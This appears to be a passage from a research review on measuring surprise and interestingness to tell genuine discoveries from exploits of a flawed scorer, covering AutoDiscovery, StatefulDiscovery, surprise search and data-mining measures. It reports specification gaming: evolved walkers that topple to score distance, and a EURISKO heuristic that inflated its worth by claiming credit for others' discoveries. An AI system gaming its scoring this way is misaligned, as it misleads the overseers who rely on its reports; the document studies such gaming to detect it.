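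For the trusting observer, the first tower resembles what psychologists Griffiths and Tenenbaum call a coincidence. Zarcone and colleagues explain the term as an event that would be more likely under an alternative explanation, but one the observer does not yet have enough support to adopt. Further coincidences can add that support. If the observer treats a second tower as independent evidence, it carries 2.29 bits of Bayesian surprise and raises the probability of a flaw from 0.05 to 0.71. A team that trusts its scorer might therefore miss the first exploit and catch the second when using Bayesian surprise.

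An observer who has never thought of a flaw can't distinguish the tower's motion from random twitching. If the only two explanations are ordinary gaits and a better gait, the motion has a likelihood of 0.01 under both, so its Bayesian surprise is zero. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out more generally that if the true form of a scientific model is missing from the candidates, neither updating beliefs nor collecting more data will introduce it. The paper's system asks a language model to propose new equations and shows it where the current ones predict badly. A designer could similarly treat high Shannon surprise with low Bayesian surprise as a hint that an explanation may be missing, although noise produces the same combination.

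Even an observer who considers all three explanations must be able to tell apart the evidence for each. The likelihoods in the first two rows come from someone who knows that toppling is a way of cheating and skipping is a way of walking. A judge would need the same knowledge of the designers' intention to give the towers a low value rating under Ritchie's criteria. When the observer sees only the distance, the probabilities of a better gait and a flaw both rise to 0.42.

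### AutoDiscovery

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of Bayesian surprise as a guide to discovery, uses a language model as the observer. Its system receives a dataset but no research question. Language-model agents propose an experiment and a hypothesis about its outcome, write and run the analysis code, interpret the output and check whether the code followed the plan. The system scores results by how much they surprise the model and uses those scores to decide which line of enquiry to pursue, so anything that surprises the model without being a real finding is an exploit.

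To measure the model's belief in a hypothesis, AutoDiscovery asks it repeatedly whether the hypothesis is true. With GPT-4o, it asked 30 times before the experiment and 30 times with the results in the prompt. Let n be the number of answers in each round, k₁ the number of "true" answers before the experiment and k₂ the number afterwards. The system represents the beliefs as Beta distributions, which are curves over the possible probabilities from 0 to 1:

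- Prior belief: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)
- Posterior belief: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

The mean of Beta(a, b) is a / (a + b). If the model answers "true" 24 times before the experiment and 3 times afterwards, its mean belief falls from 25/32 (0.78) to 28/62 (0.45).

The posterior counts both rounds of answers because the model's answers after new evidence tended not to reflect its earlier belief. Agarwal and colleagues demonstrated this with the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. The model's initial mean belief was 0.96. After they gave it 25 supporting facts and 25 contradictory ones, its new answers alone gave a belief of 0.51. Combining the two rounds gave 0.74.

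A change of belief counts as a *surprisal* only if the mean reaches or crosses 0.5, so that the model no longer leans the same way. The example above meets this condition, but if 9 of the later answers had been "true" instead of 3, the mean would have fallen only to 0.55 and the result would not have counted. If the model starts out certain, with all 30 earlier answers "true", all 30 later ones must be "false" to bring the mean down to 0.5. The original rule therefore makes it hardest to register a discovery that overturns a firmly held belief, which might be the most important kind. A revision in February 2026 lets users give the new evidence more weight.

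AutoDiscovery chooses what to investigate with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that programs also use to play board games. Each node of the tree is a hypothesis, and its children are hypotheses that the model proposed after seeing the results along that branch. To choose between branches, the system calculates

UCT(H) = (surprisals in H's branch) / N(H) + C √(2 log N(parent) / N(H)),

where N counts how often the search has visited a node and C is a constant. The first term favours branches that have produced many surprises so far. The second favours branches that the search has rarely visited. Each new result updates the totals on the path back to the root. The system also limits how many children a node may have until the search has visited it often enough, so that no single branch takes over too early.

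Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. They compared it with four other searches that used the same agents and the same definition of surprise: independent sampling, a single chain of experiments, a greedy tree search and a beam search, which keeps only the best few candidates at each level. AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more results that surprised the model than the others did, and came first on 17 of the 21 datasets. When they replaced GPT-4o with a reasoning model, o4-mini, the greedy search did as well as AutoDiscovery. These comparisons show that AutoDiscovery is good at finding results that surprise the model, but not whether those results are worth having.

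### Do the surprises matter to people?

To find out whether people would be surprised too, Agarwal and colleagues ran the search with four rewards. One was Bayesian surprise. The other three were the shares of "yes" answers the language model gave when asked whether a hypothesis was surprising, whether it was interesting, and whether it was useful. Three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject then judged each hypothesis on scales from 0 to 1.

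| Reward that guided the search | Human surprise | Human interest | Human utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The difference in surprise is very large, but the survey asked people how strongly they believed each hypothesis, not whether they were surprised. The surprise ratings presumably come from comparing those beliefs with the experimental results. That favours Bayesian surprise, the only one of the four rewards that also compares a belief with a result. The average for Bayesian surprise was 0.64 among people with low familiarity with the dataset, 0.66 with medium familiarity and 0.62 with high familiarity, so the overall figure of 0.67 cannot be an ordinary average over all of them. The gap between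 the rewards is far too wide for this discrepancy to reverse their ranking.

The ratings of interest and utility barely differ between rewards. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these qualities are too subjective to guide a search. Alternatively, surprising findings may be no more interesting or useful than others. The survey can't settle this, because people rated whether the hypothesis was interesting and whether knowing the truth about it would be useful, rather than rating the finding itself. Neither rating would reveal an exploit, since a reader who sees only a hypothesis can't tell whether the analysis behind it was sound.

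### When the analysis is wrong

A faulty analysis can surprise the model as much as a real finding. If a coding error reverses the direction of a relationship, the output contradicts the model's prior belief, which may then cross 0.5. AutoDiscovery measures belief only on a scale from false to true, so it can't separately represent the possibility that the analysis went wrong. In the walker example, this is like having no hypothesis that the scorer is flawed. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that language models sometimes introduce variables that are not in the dataset, which can lead to spurious findings if nobody supervises the models.

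They therefore checked the experiments separately. Two of the team examined 175 experiments from one dataset on body-mass index, income and saving. They judged that 98.6% of the experiments were valid tests of their hypotheses and that the code carried out 98.0% of them faithfully. These high rates come from a sample of all the experiments on that dataset, so they may not hold for the experiments that a search for surprise selects.

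The share of faulty results a reviewer sees could depend heavily on how the results are selected. Suppose 20 of 1,000 experiments are faulty, and all 20 give results that are surprising under the model, as do 40% of the sound ones. Then 20 of the 412 surprising results are faulty, or about 5%, which is still low. But if those 20 are also the most surprising, a reviewer who reads only the top 20 will see only faulty results.

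Sound code doesn't guarantee a true finding either. If all 500 hypotheses about a dataset were false and each experiment used the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, chance would make about 25 of them look true. The ones the model had rated false would be good candidates for a surprisal, and a check of the code would find no errors.

### Surprises that should have been expected

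Amayuelas and colleagues place AutoDiscovery in the curiosity tradition because its next step depends on expected learning. But they point out that it stores its results in the search tree and does not update the model, so the model evaluates each new hypothesis with its original beliefs. In the walker example, an observer who has just learned from one tower gets 0.41 bits of Bayesian surprise from a second identical one, while an observer whose beliefs are reset each time gets 2.30 bits from every tower.

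Several members of the AutoDiscovery team measured this effect in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026). They showed experts in neuroscience and social science some of the system's hypotheses, each with the five most similar earlier ones and their results. Among the hypotheses that had counted as surprising for the model, the experts thought the earlier findings already revealed much of the answer for 13 of 44 in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

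The team then gave the language model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior belief. They now counted a result as surprising if the mean belief moved by at least 0.3. Without the earlier findings, runs of 200 hypotheses had contained about 85 surprises on average. Providing the findings eliminated 53.5% of these surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, presumably by shifting the prior toward the wrong result. The net reduction was about 32 surprises per run, or 37%.

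Using the corrected measure as the reward barely changed the number of lasting surprises the search found, so the team also had to change how the system chose hypotheses. It now skips a hypothesis if earlier findings already move the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, and it prefers hypotheses unlike those it has tested. Together these changes increased the number of lasting surprises by 31% on average. They should stop the search from collecting the same surprise repeatedly, but they don't show whether that surprise came from a discovery or an error. The preference for unfamiliar hypotheses may also lead the search to new errors as readily as to new discoveries.

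### Adding the missing hypothesis

A rival system, StatefulDiscovery, explicitly allows for the possibility of error. For each pattern it finds in a dataset, it writes down a main hypothesis, some alternatives, and ways to check whether the pattern is an artefact of how people collected or analysed the data. It then runs analyses to choose between the explanations and records which ones each result supports or weakens.

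In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) compared their system of that name with AutoDiscovery and a plain coding agent on 40 tasks, using the same language model and 40 runs of code per task. Another language model scored every claim from 1 to 5 on how well the evidence supported it and on how much it added to a basic first analysis. A claim counted as high quality if it scored at least 4 on both. By that standard, 9.3% of AutoDiscovery's claims were high quality, compared with 12.3% of the plain agent's and 24.5% of StatefulDiscovery's. On average, AutoDiscovery's claims scored slightly higher than the plain agent's for what they added (2.59 against 2.47) but lower for support (3.70 against 4.22). A search for surprise that picks up some errors along with its discoveries would produce this pattern. However, StatefulDiscovery's developers ran the comparison, and they gave AutoDiscovery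 less than a tenth of the 500 experiments it had in its original tests.

One of the datasets concerns a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. A representative AutoDiscovery result was that a U-shaped relation between a name's femininity and property damage did not hold up. This result earned a high reward because the model's mean belief had fallen from 0.73 to 0.26. StatefulDiscovery looked for other explanations of the link between names and deaths, and concluded that the link was an artefact of the period, because hurricanes in the 1960s had only female names and several were catastrophic. Chen and colleagues observe that AutoDiscovery measures change in the model's belief, which may not change how anyone understands the phenomenon.

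They also built StatefulDiscovery up in stages. Adding sets of rival hypotheses, with checks for artefacts, raised the share of high-quality claims from 13.8% to 22.4%, but average support for the claims fell from 3.52 to 3.18. Adding a step that weighed the evidence for each hypothesis raised support to 3.63 and the share of high-quality claims to 26.8%, but roughly halved the number of claims. The first addition corresponds to giving the walker observer a hypothesis that the scorer has a flaw, and the second to working out which hypothesis the recording supports.

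## Does a better model of what people expected help?

StatefulDiscovery did better than a plain search for surprise partly because it listed the explanations an analyst should consider. An observer can be even more specific by writing down a prediction, or *expectation model*, and measuring how far each result departs from it. Towers and skippers are about equally unusual overall, but they might contradict different predictions.

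### Novelty, surprise and transformation

Grace and Maher's *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* (2015) restates their 2014 proposal that novelty, surprise and the transformation of a domain all involve unexpectedness. They define unexpectedness as the degree to which an observation violates an observer's confident predictions.

An artefact is novel when it breaks the observer's prediction that the domain will continue as before. Surprise is the observer's reaction to any broken prediction, including one about a trend or about which features go together. Transformation is how much the artefact changes the observer's knowledge of the domain, and therefore what they predict next. A first tower might be novel because it looks unlike earlier bodies, surprising because it travels further than anyone predicted, and transformative because the designers afterwards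 expect tall bodies to topple.

Grace and Maher distinguish unexpectedness from ignorance by requiring a confident prediction. They give each possible artefact a probability of appearing in the domain, together with the observer's confidence in that probability. A tower is unexpected to someone who has watched thousands of walkers and can make a firm prediction that the tower contradicts, but merely unfamiliar to someone who has watched only three.

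Grace and Maher argue that any of the three forms of unexpectedness can indicate creativity, but only when the result is also valuable. They repeat an old point from the study of creativity, that something novel but not valuable is just weird.

*Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) points out that a novel piece of music, one very unlike earlier pieces, can still contain few surprises because its structure stays consistent once it has begun.

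Researchers can also measure a violated expectation in different ways. Yang and Tuzhilin don't use Bayesian surprise to measure creativity, because one more example hardly changes the beliefs of an observer who already knows a great deal. They prefer to measure either how improbable the result was or how far it was from the predicted one. Of the two, distance from a prediction has the longer history in design research.

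### Surprising cars

Maher, Brady and Fisher, in *Computational Models of Surprise in Evaluating Creative Design* (2013), calculated surprise for 572 cars produced between 1878 and 2009. The data included nine numerical attributes, such as weight, engine displacement and top speed, although only 190 cars had values for all nine. For each attribute, the researchers fitted a straight line to the values of existing cars over time. The line gives a predicted value for year t, and a car's surprise is its distance from that value:

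predicted value = a + bt

surprise = |actual value − predicted value|

The Ferrari 250LM, for example, had a surprisingly high top speed for 1964.

The result depends on which cars are used to fit the line. Maher and colleagues first used every car in the dataset. This finds outliers well but can hide a car that started a trend, because its later imitators pull the line towards it. They then used only earlier cars, as a real observer would have to. For most attributes this picked out roughly the same designs, but a few extreme early cars shifted the predictions of top speed for every year that followed. Finally, they used only the preceding ten years, to simulate an observer with a limited memory. The length of this window strongly affected the results. They found that appealing, since an older person and a younger one may well find different cars surprising.

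They had not yet compared the calculated surprise with anyone's actual surprise. They also noted that a car might be surprising relative to a straight line but not to a curve.

The larger difficulty in telling exploits from discoveries is that a car with a mistyped top speed would look the same as a remarkable car. The paper may contain an example. It lists the Bugatti Type 41 Royale's engine size as surprising in 1995, but Bugatti built the Royale in the late 1920s and early 1930s. The engine was enormous for any period, but if the dataset also has the wrong date, part of the car's calculated surprise comes from a clerical error.

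### Searching for surprise

Yannakakis and Liapis, in *Searching for Surprise* (2016), used broken predictions to guide an optimizer. Their method, *surprise search*, predicts where an evolving population is heading and rewards individuals that end up somewhere else. For robots in a maze, it works as follows:

1. Group the robots in each of the last two generations into k clusters, according to where they finished.
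2. Find how far the centre of each cluster moved between those generations, and assume that it will move by the same amount again. This gives k predicted positions.
3. Score each new robot by its average distance from the n nearest predictions.

In symbols, the score of robot i is

s(i) = (1/n) Σ d(i, pⱼ),

where d is distance and the sum runs over the n predictions pⱼ nearest to the robot.

The older method, *novelty search*, uses almost the same formula but measures distance from the actual positions of robots in the current population and in an archive of earlier novel ones. Yannakakis and Liapis explain the difference with a card game. If every card so far has been different, the player expects another new card, so a new card is novel but not surprising, while a repeated card is surprising even though it isn't novel.

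*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) compared the methods on mazes full of dead ends. Small neural networks steered the robots, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. An ordinary optimizer that rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, measured in a straight line, got stuck because the way out of a dead end led away from the goal. The paper also tested two variants of surprise search, one that replaced the predictions with the current clusters and one that replaced them with random points. Each method was run 100 times per maze.

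| Method | Very hard maze: runs solved | Extremely hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise search | 99 | 67 |
| Novelty search | 85 | 48 |
| Surprise search without prediction | 88 | 39 |
| Surprise search with random predictions | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for closeness to the goal | 0 | 0 |

The version without prediction did about as well as novelty search on the very hard maze, so surprise search's advantage there seems to come from prediction rather than clustering. Some of the advantage could instead come from tuning, because Gravina and colleagues chose the settings for each maze after trying about two dozen combinations for surprise search and only six for novelty search. However, they then fixed the settings and tested both methods on 60 randomly generated mazes. Surprise search succeeded in more runs than novelty search in 40% of the mazes and in fewer runs in 8%. *Evolutionary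 Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work that combined the two methods with competition between similar robots. The combination was more efficient and reliable than novelty search alone.

Surprise search has also produced soft robots for a task much like the walker experiment, travelling as far as possible from a starting point. Gravina and colleagues report that it was as efficient as novelty search on this task and produced more varied bodies.

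These results are good evidence that departing from predictions helps a search escape dead ends, but they don't show that the departures are valuable. The maze had a separate test of success, reaching the goal, which was not part of the surprise score. A robot that passed through the outer wall because of a bug could finish far from every prediction and earn a high surprise score. Yannakakis and Liapis treat value separately and suggest requiring a minimum level of it before rewarding surprise.

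Forecasting trends can also hide an exploit that develops gradually. Suppose the bodies in one cluster averaged 14 m tall two generations ago and 16 m in the last generation. Surprise search predicts 18 m for the current one, so an 18 m tower gets a surprise score of zero even though no earlier body was that tall. If the whole population had followed the same trend, a return to ordinary walkers would be surprising.

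### Surprise about usefulness

An observer can also form expectations about usefulness. Before anyone tries an idea, the observer estimates how useful it will be and how uncertain that estimate is, then estimates both again after the trial. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which he put forward in 1912, would score highly on a measure that compares these estimates, because most geologists rejected it for decades before they accepted it.

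If both estimates take the form of bell curves, Bayesian surprise has a simple formula. Let m₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the estimate before the trial, and m₁ and σ₁ the same quantities afterwards. The change in belief is

L = ln(σ₀/σ₁) + [σ₁² + (m₁ − m₀)²] / 2σ₀² − ½.

The logarithm grows slowly as the observer becomes more certain, while the squared difference between the means grows much faster, so changing one's mind about an idea counts for more than becoming surer of an existing opinion. Multiplying L by the final usefulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a high score only to ideas that are unexpectedly useful.

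Suppose the designers define usefulness as the distance a body travels under its own power, divided by 20 m. Before the trial, they expect each of the two unusual bodies to travel 10 m, with a standard deviation of 2 m. If they accept the scorer's result as correct, their estimate for both bodies becomes 18 m, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. L is then 8.9 for each body, and multiplying it by a usefulness of 0.9 gives 8.0.

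If the designers watch the bodies instead, they see that the tower did not carry itself anywhere. Its L rises to 13.4, because 0 m is even further from what they expected, but its usefulness is zero, so the product is zero too. The skipper still scores 8.0. The measure now separates the two, but only because the designers supplied the correct usefulness, just as they had to supply the value ratings for Ritchie's criteria.

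More trials would not necessarily correct the mistake. The tower lands in the same place every time, so repeating the test with the same scorer would only make the observer more certain of the wrong answer. Scientists have a better chance of correcting such a mistake because other people can repeat their work with different equipment. In 1989, two chemists reported signs of nuclear fusion at room temperature, and it looked as if a very implausible idea had turned out to be useful. Most other laboratories that tried to reproduce the result failed.

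### Four predictions about the walkers

Expectations about different features of the walkers give different results. Suppose that the skipper's gait depends on an unusual body, with one leg far longer than the others, so that its shape is as unusual as the tower's. The observer has watched many ordinary walkers and makes four predictions:

- *Body shape.* The next body will be close to the average shape.
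- *Score.* The next body will score about 10 m.
- *Score given shape.* Odd bodies have usually walked badly, so a body as odd as these will score about 6 m.
- *Score given steps.* Ordinary walkers cover about half a metre per step, so the score will be about half the number of steps.

The skipper takes 34 steps in its ten seconds. The tower takes none.

| Prediction | Tower's departure | Skipper's departure |
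|---|---|---|
| Body shape | 6 standard deviations | 6 standard deviations |
| Score | 8 m above the predicted 10 m | 8 m above the predicted 10 m |
| Score given shape | 12 m above the predicted 6 m | 12 m above the predicted 6 m |
| Score given steps | 18 m above the predicted 0 m | 1 m above the predicted 17 m |

Only the relation between score and steps distinguishes the tower. If the skipper had an ordinary body, the prediction about shape would also single out the tower, but only by luck. That prediction would miss an exploit with an ordinary body and flag a discovery with a strange one.

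The number of steps works because it records part of what the designers wanted. Bodies that carry themselves along usually step, but someone had to realise that this was relevant. A second measurement chosen without that knowledge, such as the body's weight, might have had no useful relation to the score.

A better prediction can even make an exploit harder to find. An observer who knows some mechanics can see that an 18 m tower will probably fall and that its top will land about 18 m away. Given each body's shape, the tower's score doesn't surprise this observer, but the skipper's still does. A reviewer who inspected only surprising results would then miss the tower. To catch it, the observer must predict what would happen if bodies did what the designers wanted, rather than what will actually happen. Some experiments get such predictions from a policy that people already trust or from a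 separate group of agents.

The observer's confidence in the prediction also matters. No ordinary walker has scored without taking a step, so the prediction for zero steps extends the half-metre rule well beyond the observer's experience. An observer who recognised this might have little confidence in the prediction, and the tower would then count as less unexpected under Grace and Maher's definition.

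### When a discovery breaks the rule

A real discovery can depart from the expected relation between score and steps about as much as an exploit does. Suppose another walker covers 18 m in six bounds of 3 m each. The half-metre rule predicts 3 m, so the walker exceeds its prediction by 15 m, almost as much as the tower. But it propels itself, and the designers would probably be delighted with it.

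Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes includes an actual case. Researchers were evolving gaits for a simulated six-legged robot and wanted to know how little its feet could touch the ground. They assumed it could not walk without any foot contact, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. A device that counted footsteps would have recorded zero, as it would for the tower.

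Petrol cars with a larger engine displacement, for example, tend to have a higher top speed. An electric car has no displacement, so an observer who relied on this relation would predict that it could barely move. The relation fails because it applies only to one way of building cars, and someone looking for discoveries hopes to find new ways.

So when a result breaks the usual relation between measurements, a reviewer can tell that it came about in a different way from earlier ones. This is more informative than a high score alone because it suggests what to look at. A reviewer who sees 18 m and no steps will want to know how the body moved, and will still have to decide whether that way of moving is acceptable.

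### Calibrated surprise

Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, try to build that decision into the measure. They argue that excellent creative writing must be both surprising and *calibrated*. A choice is calibrated when it is consistent with the author's intent, the reader's reasonable expectation and the logic of reality. A good plot twist, for example, is hard to predict but fits everything the reader knows about the characters and events.

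They express this as

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where X is a choice the author makes and Y stands for all the constraints on it. H(X) is how unpredictable the choice is without knowledge of the constraints, and H(X | Y) is how unpredictable it remains with that knowledge. The difference, known as *mutual information*, is large when the constraints account for a choice that would otherwise be surprising. A string of unrelated words gets a score close to zero, because it is unpredictable with or without the constraints.

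Zou and Xu argue that strict constraints produce surprise automatically. If each of four independent constraints rules out 80% of the options, only 0.16% survive, so the survivors must be rare. But the few options that survive can still be likely ones. If a character comes home in the rain, the only choice that satisfies every constraint may be to open the front door, which is also what any reader would predict.

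To test the formula, they took 20 passages, 12 in Chinese and 8 in English, by 13 authors. A writer with more than 20 years of professional experience made each passage worse by replacing its specific choices with conventional ones. They then used Qwen1.5-7B, a fairly small language model, to get the probability of every word or part of a word, first without the preceding text and then with it. The average Shannon surprise was H(X) in the first case and H(X | Y) in the second.

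The original had the higher mutual information in all 20 pairs, averaging 0.69 bits per token (the unit of text that the model predicts), compared with 0.32 for the worsened versions. Surprise alone, H(X), did not distinguish them, since it was higher for the original in 10 pairs and for the worsened version in the other 10. Choosing the version that was more predictable in context identified the original in only 14 pairs. Mutual information compares these two measurements, and it identified the original more reliably than either did alone.

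What it adds is less clear. In theory, the three judgements draw on the author, the reader and reality. The experiment instead used the language model's probabilities for all three, with the preceding text as Y. Nobody asked the authors what they intended or checked the passages against reality. Zou and Xu acknowledge that the probabilities are only a proxy, and that they could be wrong for rare expressions or reflect biases in the model's training data. The original passages also had an advantage unrelated to quality, because the same author had written the preceding text, while somebody else had rewritten the worsened versions.

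An author could also exploit the measure by repeating an earlier paragraph word for word. Without the preceding text, the repeated paragraph would be as unpredictable as the original, but with it, a capable language model would predict almost every word. The mutual information would therefore be very high, even though the repetition would add nothing to the story.

For the walkers, the result depends on what Y contains. In the example used for Bayesian surprise, knowing that the scorer has a flaw reduces the Shannon surprise of the tower's motion by 3.86 bits. If Y is the scorer's code, the tower therefore looks like a strong example of calibrated surprise, because few people would predict it but it makes sense to anyone who has read the code. If Y is instead the requirement that bodies walk, knowing it makes the motion 1.79 bits more surprising.

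The judgements Zou and Xu require would have to come from different sources. The simulator's physics could represent the logic of reality, and the tower would pass that test because tall objects do fall over. People watching the recording could supply the reasonable expectation, and some might accept that a body rewarded for distance would topple. The tower clearly fails only on intent, which has to come from the designers or a description they wrote.

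A follow-up, *Creative Quality Alignment* (Zou and Xu, 2026), fine-tunes a small language model on experts' written reasoning to make it more sensitive to intent, audience and reality. A similar approach to the walkers would require the designers to explain why a fall does not count as walking but an unfamiliar gait does. They could do this for only a sample of bodies, but the model would then have to apply their reasoning correctly to exploits outside the sample.

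## What do measures of interestingness add?

An unusual result can still be dull. A walker with seven legs of different lengths that shuffles 9 m may be unlike any earlier body and contradict several predictions, but few designers would want to study it. Measures of interestingness are meant to rank such results low. Researchers have developed them for programs that look for patterns in databases, invent mathematics or choose their own tasks to learn.

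### Scoring rules from the data alone

Data-mining programs often report patterns as rules of the form "IF A THEN B". *Objective* measures of interestingness use only the data behind a rule. The most familiar are:

- *Support* is the share of all records that contain both A and B.
- *Confidence* is the share of the records containing A that also contain B.
- *Lift* is the confidence divided by the share of all records that contain B. If it is above 1, B is more common alongside A than in the data as a whole.

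*Interestingness measures for data mining* (Geng and Hamilton, 2006) surveys measures of interestingness, and notes on the survey from the University of Regina include an example database of five transactions. Item V appears in four transactions, S and T appear together in three, and all three items appear together in two. The rule "IF V THEN S and T" therefore has a support of 2/5 and a confidence of 2/4. Its lift is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83, so S and T appear together less often in transactions with V than in the database as a whole.

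The ten walkers used earlier to test Ritchie's criteria can also serve as a database. Six ordinary walkers scored 10 m, while two towers and two skippers scored 18 m.

| Rule | Support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF V THEN S and T | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| IF a body takes no steps THEN it scores 18 m | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| IF a body skips THEN it scores 18 m | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The rules about the towers and the skippers tie on all three measures. They would tie on any measure that used the same counts, because each rule covers two of the ten bodies and both of those bodies scored 18 m.

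High values don't guarantee interest either. *Evaluating the Correlation Between Objective Rule Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest* (Carvalho, Freitas and Ebecken, 2005) gives the example "IF a patient is pregnant THEN the patient is female". Its confidence is 100%, and if half the patients are female its lift is 2, but no doctor would learn anything from it. The paper also cites one study in which medical experts found fewer than 1% of the discovered rules interesting, and another in which doctors gained new insights from rules that were right only 40–60% of the time.

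### Comparing the measures with experts

*Evaluation of Rule Interestingness Measures with a Clinical Dataset on Hepatitis* (Ohsaki, Kitaguchi and colleagues, 2004) compared 39 objective measures with the opinions of one medical expert. In two rounds, a system produced rules for predicting the course of hepatitis, and the expert labelled each rule by how interesting he found it. Recall, which for a rule "if A, then B" is the share of records with B that also contain A, agreed with him best in the first round but came ninth in the second. Credibility rose from 34th to first. Six measures did well in both rounds, including peculiarity, a form of novelty based on how far a rule lies from the others.

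A few of the rules suggested to the expert that the results of a blood test for liver damage rise and fall over three years, which contradicted medical common sense. Rules from the second round made him more confident. Such a cycle could be a discovery or an artefact of how the hospital collected its data, and he had good reason to find it interesting in either case.

Carvalho and colleagues tested 11 measures on eight datasets, on subjects including intensive care, university admissions and the census. One person who knew the data rated nine rules from each dataset, from 1 for a relationship they already knew to 3 for new knowledge. The correlation between measure and rating was strong, at least 0.6 in the right direction, in 31 of the 88 combinations of measure and dataset, or 35%. This figure overstates the agreement because it includes two perfect correlations from cases where the measure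 could be calculated for only two rules, and a straight line fits any two points.

In three of the datasets, most of the measures worked well. In each of the other five, only one did, and it usually differed from dataset to dataset. The measure designed to capture surprise had the worst average rank, and in three datasets it tended to favour the rules that people found dull.

The top rating means that a rule was new to the person who rated it. A rule that came from an error in the database would probably be new to them too, so a measure that matched these ratings perfectly could still give high scores to errors as well as discoveries.

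### What the user believes

*Subjective* measures also depend on the person reading the results. *On Subjective Measures of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery* (Silberschatz and Tuzhilin, 1995) gives two reasons why someone might find a pattern interesting. It may be *unexpected*, or it may be *actionable*, meaning that the person can act on it to their advantage.

Silberschatz and Tuzhilin conclude that unexpectedness and actionability are independent in general, although they often occur together. Their examples come from a university's course evaluations. Students usually rate instructors more highly than courses, so if one professor's own ratings are consistently lower than those of his courses, the pattern is unexpected. It is also actionable, because the head of department can encourage him to work on his teaching. A response rate of 8%, when 60–90% is normal, is unexpected but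 not actionable, because the head has no control over it. Another set of good ratings for a popular professor is expected, but it is actionable because the head can nominate her for an award.

They measure unexpectedness by how much a pattern p changes the user's beliefs:

I(p) = Σ |P(α | p) − P(α)| / P(α),

where the sum runs over all the beliefs α. Suppose a user gives a probability of 0.85 to the belief that instructors usually get higher ratings than their courses. In the paper's example, a report that fits this belief raises the probability to 0.89, and a report that contradicts it lowers the probability to 0.79. The formula gives about 0.05 for the first report and 0.07 for the second (the paper prints 0.076, which doesn't match its own formula), so the contradiction is more interesting.

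This measure has the same limitation as Bayesian surprise. With the beliefs and likelihoods from the earlier walker example, the tower and the skipper both score 14.9.

Silberschatz and Tuzhilin's advice on handling contradictions is more useful here. They distinguish *hard* beliefs, which no evidence can change, from *soft* ones. If more students seem to have answered a survey than took the course, that contradicts a hard belief, so the data must be wrong. If someone seems to have driven 250 miles in two hours, that contradicts a soft belief, so the user should check the data and revise the belief only if the data are correct.

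In the AlphaEvolve study, Razborov's theorem was a hard belief, and it showed that the scorer was faulty. The mathematicians' expectation about the pairs of constants was a soft belief that turned out to be wrong.

The designers of the walkers could adopt the hard belief that a body can't travel without taking a step. They would then correctly reject the tower, but they would also reject the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows. With a soft belief, they would check both.

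### AM and EURISKO

Programs that invent mathematics need a way to judge what is interesting, because most of the definitions and conjectures they could form are trivial. Douglas Lenat's program AM had 243 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. Lenat and Brown explain in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that some directed it towards promising topics and others judged its discoveries for utility and "interestingness".

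*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) attributes much of AM's success to its programming language, LISP. AM formed new concepts by altering short LISP programs. LISP is so closely related to mathematics that many of the altered programs happened to define worthwhile concepts. AM's results are therefore weak evidence that its heuristics could pick out a good concept from many bad ones.

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also create and revise heuristics. It gave each concept and heuristic a worth between 0 and 1,000 and recorded its creator. The science writer George Johnson describes its use in a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Energy guns started with a worth of 500, but EURISKO eventually lowered this to 100 after finding that it could easily give ships enough armour to resist them. At first Lenat was listed as the creator of every concept, but as EURISKO played, more and more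 concepts were credited to heuristics.

EURISKO's fleet won the game's national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played before. Rule changes then nullified most of the fleet's unusual features, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new design. Lenat wanted to win under the published rules in an unforeseen way, and the first fleet did that, so for him it was a discovery. Someone who wanted the rules to reward conventional fleets could call the same fleet an exploit.

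In an often-repeated story about EURISKO, one heuristic reached a very high worth by adding its name to the list of creators of valuable discoveries that other heuristics had made. Worth was supposed to show which heuristics led to valuable results, so this was an exploit of a measure of interestingness. A reviewer who used worth to decide what to read first would have started with that heuristic. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes the problem more generally, saying that some of EURISKO's heuristics behaved like parasites and captured the criterion used to score them.

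### Learning what mathematicians find interesting

Colton's program HR replaced AM's many heuristics with a smaller set of explicit measures. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, reimplemented five of them:

- *Applicability* is the share of known cases that are examples of the concept. Among the numbers from 1 to 10, "even" scores 0.5 and "prime" scores 0.4.
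- *Comprehensibility* is 1 divided by the number of steps it took to build the concept.
- *Parsimony* is 1 divided by the number of inputs and outputs the concept has.
- *Productivity* is the share of the theory's contents that the program built using the concept.
- *Novelty* depends on how many other concepts have exactly the same examples.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried to learn a better measure. A language model wrote and repeatedly revised interestingness measures as short Python programs. Each measure guided a program that built theories, and the researchers scored the measure by how many well-known concepts and theorems this program rediscovered in 60 seconds. For number theory, the targets were 180 items from a textbook. The table shows the results for theories that started from basic arithmetic.

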